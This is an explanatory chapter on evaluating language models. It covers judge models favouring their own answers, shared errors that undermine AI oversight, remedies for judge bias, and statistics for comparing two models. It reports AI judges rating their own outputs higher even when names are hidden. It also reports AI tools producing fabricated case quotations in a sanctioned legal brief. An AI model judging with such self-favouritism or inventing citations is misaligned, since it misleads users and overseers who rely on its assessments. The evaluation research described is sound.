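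Counting wins alone would have been a misleading way to measure how much models favor their own answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals', but the other judges also rated them highly. Scores can mislead too. GPT-5.6 Terra marked harshly, giving its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did on a scale of 0 to 5, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of its rivals'.

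Hiding the names didn't prevent the bias, and revealing them on 200 of the questions reduced it slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges were evidently responding to something in the answers themselves. The bias didn't depend on the scoring criteria either, since it was 1.26 places when judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without criteria. It was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated conversations with patients.

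The preference also extends to other models from the same company. Ansari and colleagues report that judges ranked the two answers from their own company's models an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. If all judges count equally in these averages, the two results together imply an advantage of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for the answer from its company's other model. Having one OpenAI model judge another's answers would therefore remove little of the bias.

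The study has no reference answers, and its review by doctors is unfinished, so it can't show which judges were right. A model with knowledge the others lack will write a better answer and also rank that answer higher, and this method counts the difference as bias. Careless judging by a weak model can also look like bias. A judge that ranked at random would put every answer in place 4.5 on average, so if Qwen ranked that way, it would appear to favor its own answers. Carelessness can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because random ranking would have raised its answers by only 0.2 places. Either Sol favors its own way of answering or it has more knowledge than the other models. The test by Roytburg and colleagues could help separate those explanations if the questions had reference answers.

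### Judges that share mistakes with the models they judge

Many rankings leave out the judge's own answers, but that isn't enough if judges also favour other models that resemble them. To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues developed a measure of resemblance called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). CAPA works like Cohen's kappa, explained earlier, but uses a different figure for chance agreement.

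Two accurate models often agree just because both are right. If they are right at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂ on questions with *n* options, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree at a rate of *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*n* − 1). CAPA measures only the agreement beyond this rate.

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, with both right on 70% and both wrong on 10%. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. If they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, they agree on 80% of questions and CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. If they always choose different wrong options, they agree on 70% and CAPA is 0.13. An older measure, based only on whether each model is right or wrong, is 0.375 in both cases.

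CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to each option. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. This makes a difference when models are unsure, because their top choices can differ even when their probabilities are nearly identical. For example, one model might give two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 while another gives them 0.51 and 0.49.

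Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how closely it resembled each judge. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% compared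 with 41%.

This probably happens because a judge marks a wrong answer right when it makes the same error. The leaderboard study described earlier found the same problem when one model's answers served as the key for weaker models. But Goel and colleagues found only a correlation, and their control for accuracy is imperfect because it is based on the multiple-choice answers, while the judges marked free-text ones.

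Goel and colleagues also tested whether models are becoming more alike. They sorted 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, both on MMLU-Pro and on the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. This trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Question difficulty explains little of it, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Faulty answer keys, discussed earlier, could account for some of the trend.

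If the trend is real, better judges may also be less independent of the models they judge and of each other. Goel and colleagues warn that this could undermine panels of judge models. In another experiment, they trained stronger models on labels written by weaker ones. The stronger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes beforehand, which is a reason to look for models that differ.

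### Which remedies for biased judges work

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The tests ran from April to June 2025, so all five models are now old.

Soumik measured the effect of formatting by making pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with features such as headings and lists. A fair judge should call these a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.72 for Gemini Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. In a similar test with padded answers, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the padded answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one.

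Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. To compare the judges with human readers, Soumik and one other person each chose between the answers in 30 of these pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce. With just 60 human verdicts, their true rate of choosing the formatted answer could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 70%. That is enough to show that a judge at 97% differs from these two readers, but not to conclude much about a judge at 73% or about readers in general.

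The main remedies were to ask twice with the answers swapped and call a tie if the verdict changed; to have the judge score five criteria; to have it reason step by step before its verdict; and to combine all three. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched the correct label. The MT-Bench labels come from human preferences. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better, but the other is superficially appealing.

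| Judge | MT-Bench: no remedy | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combination | LLMBar: no remedy | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
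| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The combination gave the best results on MT-Bench for three judges, and the gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The paper is inconsistent about whether Claude's gain from reasoning alone was also significant after the correction. On LLMBar, the same combination made three judges worse, and swapping alone lowered all five judges' scores by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

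Ties explain much of this reversal. People called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs a tie, so a judge that always picks a winner can match them on at most 76%. The combination increased Gemini Flash's ties from 17 to 65. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, so a judge that turns its doubtful verdicts into ties loses some correct ones. Claude's improvement on MT-Bench has another cause, because the combination halved its ties. The right remedy therefore depends on whether two answers can be equally good.

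Step-by-step reasoning is the safest choice of the four, since it never lowered a judge's score on either test. It also reduced the preference for formatting, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. But it made GPT-4o, which had been neutral about padding, prefer the padded answer by 0.26. Anyone who adopts a remedy should therefore check whether it has introduced a new bias.

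### Karpathy's council of models

Merging answers involves more than choosing between them. Products such as Perplexity's Model Council do this where users can't see it, but the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published the code for a simple version, llm-council, in late November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes his description, and the technology news site VentureBeat explains the steps.

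The program first sends the user's question to four models, which by default were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. At this stage, any agreement is between answers the models produced separately.

Each model then reads the answers without names and ranks them for accuracy and insight. VirtusLab, a software company, says these include the model's own answer, although VentureBeat mentions only the other models' answers. VirtusLab quotes Karpathy as saying that removing the names stops a model from favouring anyone. The results from Ansari and colleagues suggest otherwise, since their judges favoured their own answers even when the answers had no names.

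Finally, a model acting as chair reads the question, the four answers and the rankings, and writes the reply. The default chair was Gemini 3, which belongs to the same family as one of the four models that answered.

Karpathy remarked that the models often ranked another model's answer above their own, but a model can do this and still favor itself. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own medical answers about sixth out of eight, still higher than the other judges ranked them. In discussions of book chapters, the council consistently praised GPT-5.1, while Karpathy found it too wordy and preferred Gemini. These are one reader's impressions, but they fit the medical study, in which an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher.

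A chair can improve on a majority vote if it recognises when the minority is right. In the savings example, ChatGPT and Copilot would each give the chair a plan for investing £25,000, and Gemini would give it a correction. A good chair would flag both plans as unsafe because of the correction. A poor one might follow the majority, or state the £20,000 limit in one paragraph and recommend a £25,000 plan in the next.

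Neither Karpathy's remarks nor VentureBeat's account includes a test of how often the chair keeps a correct minority answer. Such a test would also have to count the correct majority answers that the chair overturns. In Kohli's nine-model test, among the items that some models got right and others got wrong, the vote was right on 430 and wrong on 229. A chair that chose the right answer on 30% of those 229 items would gain 69 correct answers, but it would lose them all if it also overturned 16% of the 430 correct majorities. A chair that often picks the minority answer can therefore easily do worse than a simple count of votes.

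### When models read each other's answers first

The council's rankings and final reply aren't further independent evidence, because the models have read the other answers by then. The same applies to tools in which models discuss a question before settling on an answer.

In the earlier example, three models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and err independently. Suppose the second and third models now see the first one's answer and copy it half the time, whether or not it is right.

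| | Separate answers | Two models copy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 80% | 80% |
| All three are right | 51.2% | 64.8% |
| All three give the same wrong answer | 0.09% | 5.7% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 99.8% | 91.9% |

The models agree much more often but are no more accurate. A unanimous answer is wrong about 8% of the time instead of 0.2%, and a reader could not tell from the final answers which situation they were in.

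Discussion can also help if models are more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one. To test this, a researcher would record each model's answer before and after it reads the others, then count the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Soumik cites *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma et al., 2025) as evidence that adding perspectives in such systems can strengthen some biases instead of reducing them.

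### The brief that several AI tools checked

A model that checks a text also begins by reading someone else's answer, but it can still catch a contradiction or a wrong date that the writer missed. Microsoft's Critique feature, described earlier, relies on this kind of check. Its reported 7-point lead was over a different research system, so the figure doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

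In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal about unpaid commission and wages, the plaintiff's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, relied on AI checks alone. The Court of Appeal's opinion of 12 September 2025, reprinted in APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), gives the facts. Mostafavi wrote first drafts of the briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors, and filed the results without reading them. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were false. Most of the cases existed but didn't contain the quoted words. For instance, the brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on repeated motions for summary judgment, which that decision never mentions. The court ordered Mostafavi to pay $10,000.

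The opinion lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok among the tools Mostafavi relied on, but doesn't say which of them checked the briefs. *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025) says that Claude, Gemini and Grok did, and that the tools "amplified each other's fabrications". Mixon, managing attorney at the same appellate district, was writing in a personal capacity. The opinion doesn't support the claim about amplification. It doesn't say what Mostafavi asked the tools, whether they could look up cases or what they replied. The case shows that false quotations can remain after several AI checks, but not how often that happens or why it did here. The opposing lawyers apparently also missed the false quotations until the court raised them.

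According to Mixon, each tool was given properly formatted citations and couldn't detect that they were invented. That is plausible for a tool that can't look up cases. Such a tool can judge only whether a passage sounds like something a court would write, and an invented quotation usually does. If the tool finds nothing wrong, the user learns only that the passage sounds right, which was already clear from reading it.

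A model can provide better evidence if it answers the question without seeing the first answer. Someone who doubted the *Schimmel* quotation could ask a second model what the case was about, without showing it the brief or mentioning summary judgment. If the model knew the case, it would describe a different subject, which would expose the problem. It could also invent something, but two models working separately would be very unlikely to invent the same long quotation word for word. Matching quotations would therefore be some evidence that the quotation is real, though both models might have copied a false one from the same website. Even so, the opinion requires the lawyer responsible for a court paper to personally read and verify every citation in it.

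## How to design a comparison that supports its conclusion

Suppose a housing charity uses model A to answer staff questions about leave, expenses, pay and IT, based on its own policies. The developer has released a newer, more expensive version, model B, and the charity has to decide whether to switch. If it pasted ten questions into both and chose the model whose answers looked better, the result could easily be due to chance, and the better-looking answers could be wrong.

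No settled standard exists for a more careful test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The steps below are therefore a sensible design rather than an official one.

### Decide what counts as better

The charity should write down the decision and the criterion before anyone sees an answer. Otherwise people can pick whichever criterion favours the model they already like. Here, the charity will switch to B if B's share of correct answers is at least five percentage points higher, because it doesn't think a smaller lead would justify the cost. An answer is correct if it matches the policy and leaves out nothing that would change what the staff member does.

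The criterion also has to cover refusals. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval part 3*, which is about questions on food assistance in the United States, points out that a model judged only on accuracy might refuse every eligibility question, because the answer depends on facts the user hasn't given. Propel therefore counts a refusal as a failure when the policies contain the answer, and as correct when they don't.

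Other qualities matter too. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked a government chatbot 26,000 questions, and the team measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and trust. The charity can measure all of these, but it should choose one in advance to decide the comparison. Comparing two equally good models on five unrelated measures gives a 23% chance that at least one measure will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

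### Use questions that staff have asked

The charity should draw its test questions from its log of real use, with personal details removed, because questions that managers make up tend to be clearer than the ones staff type. Leena AI's *Model selection for Knowledge Management*, a software company's guide for customers, suggests using 30 to 50 logged questions, weighted towards those that users get wrong.

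Weighting the sample like this helps find weaknesses, but it gives a misleading accuracy figure. Suppose a fifth of staff questions are hard, and A gets 55% of the hard ones and 90% of the others right. Its accuracy in real use is 83%, but it would score 72.5% on a test in which half the questions are hard. A random sample avoids this problem. The charity can add more hard questions, as long as it reports the results on those separately.

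It should also write a few dozen questions whose answers it already knows, to cover cases that are rare in the log but where a mistake would be serious. Some should concern a rule that has recently changed. Others should contain a false assumption, for example by asking how to claim an allowance that doesn't exist, and some should ask about something the policies don't cover. It should keep these results separate from those of the random sample too.

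If 30 people asked about mileage after a policy change, a model that misreads the policy will probably get all 30 questions wrong. These questions should stay in the sample because they reflect what staff ask, but the analysis should treat them as a group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score.

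### Collect the answers under the same conditions

The charity should give both models the same instructions, policy documents and search access, and record the exact version and settings of each. Otherwise a difference in setup could look like a difference between models. If the models can search the web, the charity should run both at about the same time, because the pages they find may change.

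The comparison should use the same settings staff will use. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers steadier. A model that gets one question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time may, at the lowest temperature, always get the first right and the second wrong. Its answers are then repeatable, but its score depends more heavily on which questions are in the test.

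Each question needs a new session with memory turned off, so that earlier questions and answers don't influence the next reply. The charity should collect three answers to each question from each model, because a single answer can't show whether the model would give the same answer again. If it compares only one of the three, it should pick that one at random, because the best of three would be better than what staff will usually get.

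### Check the facts before asking for a preference

A colleague who won't be marking removes the models' names and puts each pair of answers in random order. This keeps the markers' opinions of the models from affecting the marks and stops position effects from favouring either model.

The markers first check each answer against the policy itself, since their memory of it may be out of date. They then say which answer they prefer, but only for questions that both models got right, so a longer or friendlier answer can't make up for a wrong one. If the charity asked for preferences first, markers might check their favourite less strictly.

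The form should let raters mark "tie" or "both wrong". Raters forced to choose between two equally good answers effectively pick at random, which adds noise to the results. If both answers are wrong, a forced choice hides the most important finding, which is that neither model can be trusted with that question.

Two people should independently mark the same 60 or so questions. Cohen's kappa, explained earlier, measures how far their agreement exceeds chance. If they often disagree about correctness, the criterion or the policy is probably unclear, and the charity should fix that before anyone marks the rest. Disagreement about preference may just reflect different tastes.

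The charity can also test the procedure itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with a "null test", a comparison of two samples from the same model. The markers would compare two batches of A's answers without knowing that both came from A. If one batch clearly wins, something other than the model is affecting the marks.

### When a judge model does the marking

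With 400 questions and three answers from each model, the charity has 2,400 answers to check. At two minutes each, this would take 80 hours, so the charity may want to use a judge model instead.

The main danger is that the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose A and B are both right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from either. It also accepts 30% of A's wrong answers and 60% of B's, because B's mistakes sound more plausible. It will then accept 78% of A's answers and 84% of B's, so B will appear six points better even though the two are equally accurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into its estimates and criticises the common practice of treating a judge's verdicts as the truth.

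High overall agreement with people doesn't rule out this problem. In an example from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), six judge models scored 860 student texts about four topics, and their average agreed well with human markers (kappa = 0.66). A standard test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 texts showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low, and with so many texts this was enough to produce a false finding.

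The remedy is to have people mark a random sample and use it to correct the judge. Suppose the judge puts B six points ahead over all the questions. On the sample that people also marked, the judge puts B seven points ahead and the people put it three ahead. The judge overstated B's lead by four points, so the corrected lead is two. The margin of error must include the uncertainty in that correction, which is large when the sample is small. Arawjo's software does this with a method called prediction-powered inference. On the student texts, the corrected difference was not significant (p = 0.31).

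Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-marked answers for each model, and the same questions for both. The markers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. Anyone who adjusts the judge's instructions should use other questions to do it, because a judge tuned on the sample will look more accurate than it is. If the judge picks the better of two answers, the charity should compare its choices with people's, with each pair shown in both orders.

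The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring this uncertainty made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so the real margins of error were two to three times as wide as they seemed. A small pilot with several judges and wordings can show how much these choices matter for a particular task.

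A corrected judge saves less work than people might expect. In Arawjo's formula, *m* is the number of answers that people mark, *N* is the number that the judge marks, and *r* is the correlation between their marks. Together they are worth as much as

*m* / [1 − *r*²(1 − *m*/*N*)]

answers marked by people alone. If people mark 60 of the charity's 400 questions and *r*² is 0.4, the lowest value Arawjo recommends aiming for, the result is worth 91 human-marked questions. With a much better judge, at 0.8, it is worth 188.

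For a test of this size, the charity would do better to have people mark one answer per question from each model, which is 800 answers, or about 27 hours of work. They can then check each model's other two answers to a question more quickly by looking for differences from the first. A judge model could still help with style. In a New Zealand government test described in dns.govt.nz's *Humanising the machine*, GPT-4o-mini helped mark tone and plain language using eight true-or-false statements, while people marked completeness and whether the answer met the user's need.

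### How many questions are enough

If staff have no preference between two models on average, each decided comparison is like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

| Result | p-value | Plausible range for the true win rate (95%) |
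|---|---|---|
| 7 to 3 | 0.34 | 35% to 93% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.02 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 60 to 40 | 0.057 | 50% to 70% |
| 65 to 35 | 0.004 | 55% to 74% |

A 7 to 3 result is unremarkable, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in three. A 60 to 40 result is borderline, even with ten times as many questions.

To plan a test, the charity needs to know how many comparisons would probably reveal a preference of a given size. The next table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of a significant result.

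| True win rate | Decided comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 50 |
| 65% | about 85 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Ties don't count towards that number, so if markers call 44% of pairs a tie, 780 decided comparisons require about 1,400 questions.

Correctness needs a slightly different calculation. Suppose the charity tests 200 questions, with one answer from each model, and gets these results:

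| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 158 | 8 |
| A is wrong | 18 | 16 |

Model A scores 83% and model B scores 88%. Only the 26 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to show which is more accurate. B got 18 of these right and A got eight. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, one of several tests in a free software library that *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes.

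*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a quick way to estimate the margin of error in advance. On many tests, the standard error of the difference between two similar models is about √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], where *p* is a model's accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. At 85% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points with 40 questions, 5 points with 200 and 3.5 points with 400. A 40-question test can identify a very bad model, but it can't reliably detect the five-point difference that matters to the charity.

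Miller's formula gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If exactly one model is right on 13% of questions and the true gap is five points, the charity needs

7.85 × (0.13 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 400 questions.

Researchers should choose the sample size before starting the comparison. If they checked the results at five evenly spaced points and stopped as soon as the difference became significant, they would find a false winner between two equally accurate models about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

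A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the models are equally good. In the 200-question test, B's true lead could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to ten points. But suppose B leads by one point after 400 questions, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The plausible range is then −2.5 to 4.5 points. All of it falls below the five-point limit the charity chose in advance, so the charity can conclude that any advantage is too small to justify the cost.

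Comparing more than two options makes it more likely that the highest scorer is not the best. Arawjo tested eight prompts for a small model that sorted customer-support requests. With 20 requests, picking the highest scorer would have selected an inferior prompt 43% of the time. Even 80 requests were usually enough to rule out only the worst prompt and about two others.

Chandrahas compared nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test with about 14,000 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Those gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points, and each would have been significant without the correction for all 36 possible comparisons between the nine models. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so a test using each model's answers to the same questions might well find significant differences between some of these neighbours.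 For more complex tests, NIST recommends statistical models that in many cases measure the uncertainty more precisely, and demonstrates them on 22 language models.

### Why repeated answers are not new questions

Suppose the charity asks ten questions and B wins 7 to 3. It then collects ten answers to each question from each model. If the models never change their answers, B wins 70 to 30. A test that treats these as 100 separate comparisons gives a p-value below 0.0001, but the charity has learned nothing new about which model would do better on other questions.

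A model's score depends partly on chance, both in which questions are in the test and in which answers the model happens to give. Repeating the questions reduces only the second kind of chance. In an example from Miller, where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, using two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and using four reduces it by half. Even an unlimited number would reduce it by only two thirds.

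In another of Miller's examples, two models each answer 198 questions once. The smallest difference between them that the comparison would detect with 80% probability is 13.2 points. Answering each question ten times reduces this to 7.5 points, while answering 1,980 different questions once each would reduce it to 4.2 points.

Collecting several answers to each question is worthwhile when new questions are hard to find. Wang found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually contributes more to the uncertainty than the choice of questions does. On a test with 164 programming problems, two models' scores typically have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that both models had the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduces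 it to between 2 and 4.

The correct method is to average each model's marks on a question and then analyse one difference per question. If A is right in one of its three answers and B in all three, B leads by two thirds of a point on that question. With three answers to each of 400 questions, the sample size is still 400, not 1,200. Marks on rewordings of a question should be averaged with marks on the original in the same way.

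### Two versions of the same model

Looking up A and B on a public leaderboard could save the charity time but mislead it, because strangers' prompts differ from its own and because A and B are two versions of one model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.8 million votes from Arena and found that Arena's scores make closely related models look more evenly matched than they are.

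Arena predicts each match-up from the Bradley–Terry scores described earlier, one per model. For example, Llama 3 70B should have won 60.3% of decided votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, judging by both models' results against other models. When voters compared the two directly, the 70B model won 64.7% of 7,797 votes.

This is probably because related models have so much in common. When two unrelated models differ in tone, layout and content, voters with different tastes prefer different answers. Two versions of one model may differ in only a few details, so if one handles those details better, most voters will choose it. Pairs with more similarly worded answers did tend to show a stronger effect, but Bakshi and colleagues can't say for certain what caused it.

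Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect as a multiplier on the logarithm of the odds. For two versions of one model it was 1.37, which turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57% and one of 70% into 76%. It was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. The figure for versions comes from only 17 pairs and falls to 1.21 when the analysis includes ties. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction. When they applied corrections learned from older votes to newer models, they couldn't establish that the corrections improved predictions of who would win, so the charity shouldn't just multiply the logarithm of the published odds by 1.37.

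A direct comparison avoids the problem. Bakshi and colleagues simulated how accurately each method would estimate the win rate of a new version against the old one. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Decided votes | New version against unrelated models | New version against old version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

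About 260 direct votes reduce the typical error to three points. With indirect votes, an error of about 2.5 points remains no matter how many people vote. The simulation assumes the multipliers are correct, so it shows what follows from the finding but isn't separate evidence for it.

A typical error of three points corresponds to a 95% margin of about six. With 260 votes, a true win rate of 55% would produce a significant result only about 36% of the time, which is why the earlier table lists 780 as the number needed. Related models also tie more often. On Arena, voters declared a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions, compared with 35% for unrelated models. At the 44% rate, getting 260 decided votes takes about 460 questions.

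In the charity's test, both models might answer about 316 of the 400 questions correctly. If markers call 44% of those pairs a tie, they will prefer one answer in about 177. That is nearly enough to detect a 60% win rate but far too few to detect 55%. The charity can accept this because it chose correctness as the deciding measure.

### Measure what agreement is worth

The charity could also run both models on every question and send only their disagreements to the personnel team. This is safe only if the models are nearly always right when they agree. Two versions of one model may well share many errors, so the charity needs to check how often their shared answers are right on its own questions.

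The 200-question test gives an estimate of how often the two models are wrong when they agree. Both were right on 158 questions and both were wrong on 16. If they gave the same wrong answer to six of those 16, they agreed on 164 questions and were wrong on 3.7% of them.

To test whether this holds in daily use, the charity should randomly sample 60 questions on which the models agreed and have someone check the answers against the policies. If 5% of all agreed answers were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only 4.6% of the time. So if the checker finds none, the error rate is probably below about 5%.

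| Wrong answers among 60 | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 12% |

If a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of answers checked gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. To show that the rate is probably below 1%, the charity would need to check about 300 agreed answers and find no mistakes.

The sample has to be random, because if staff report only the answers that look odd, they will miss the plausible mistakes that two models are most likely to share. The charity must also decide beforehand what counts as agreement. For example, it could count two answers as agreeing if both would lead a staff member to do the same thing.

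The overall error rate can be low even if the rate for one subject is high. If only five of the 60 answers concern pay and all five are right, the error rate for pay could still be as high as 45%. The charity should either check more answers about pay or keep sending those questions to a person. It should repeat the audit whenever a model or an important policy changes. Between audits, it can use the contradictory pairs of claims described earlier to find some shared errors without needing known answers.

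The charity should also compare the result with the error rate of one model alone. In the example, B alone is wrong 12% of the time and the agreed answers are wrong 3.7%, so agreement is useful. If the two rates were about the same, the second model would add cost without making the answers more trustworthy.

### A procedure for a single question

Someone with one question can't measure error rates, but can use a second model to find out what to check. Suppose an employee with 25 days of annual leave is moving from working five days a week to three on 1 July, and wants to know how much leave they will get this year.

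1. Ask each model in a new chat, neutrally and without suggesting an answer. "How much leave will I get this year?" is better than "I'll get 20 days, won't I?" or "Is it 20 days or 25?"

2. Break the answers into separate claims and compare them one by one. Here, the claims might be the date the leave year starts, the number of days earned before and after the change, and whether public holidays are included.

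3. Look up every disputed claim in a source outside the models. If one answer includes public holidays and the other doesn't, the employment contract should settle it. Asking a third model would only add another vote.

4. Find the agreed claim on which most of the answer depends, and look that up too.

The wording of a question matters because even strong models can follow a wrong suggestion. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions, first alone and then with a hint towards a plausible wrong answer, such as a user's belief or a note from an answer key. Of the questions each model got right without a hint, GPT-5.5 got 10.5% wrong with one, Claude Opus 4.8 got 12.0% wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 12.9% wrong. Irrelevant text barely changed these models' accuracy, so the suggestion itself must have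 caused most of the errors. The researchers designed the hints to mislead, and everyday questions may mislead less often. But if two models receive the same wrong suggestion, both may adopt it and appear to confirm each other.

The last step is the easiest to skip because nothing in the answers draws attention to a claim both models make. Suppose both models assume that the leave year starts in January. Both calculate 12.5 days for the first half of the year and 7.5 for the second, for a total of 20. If the employer's leave year starts in April, the employee earns 6.25 days before the change and 11.25 after it, or 17.5 days. Both models did the arithmetic correctly, but checking the start date in the staff handbook would have revealed the mistake.
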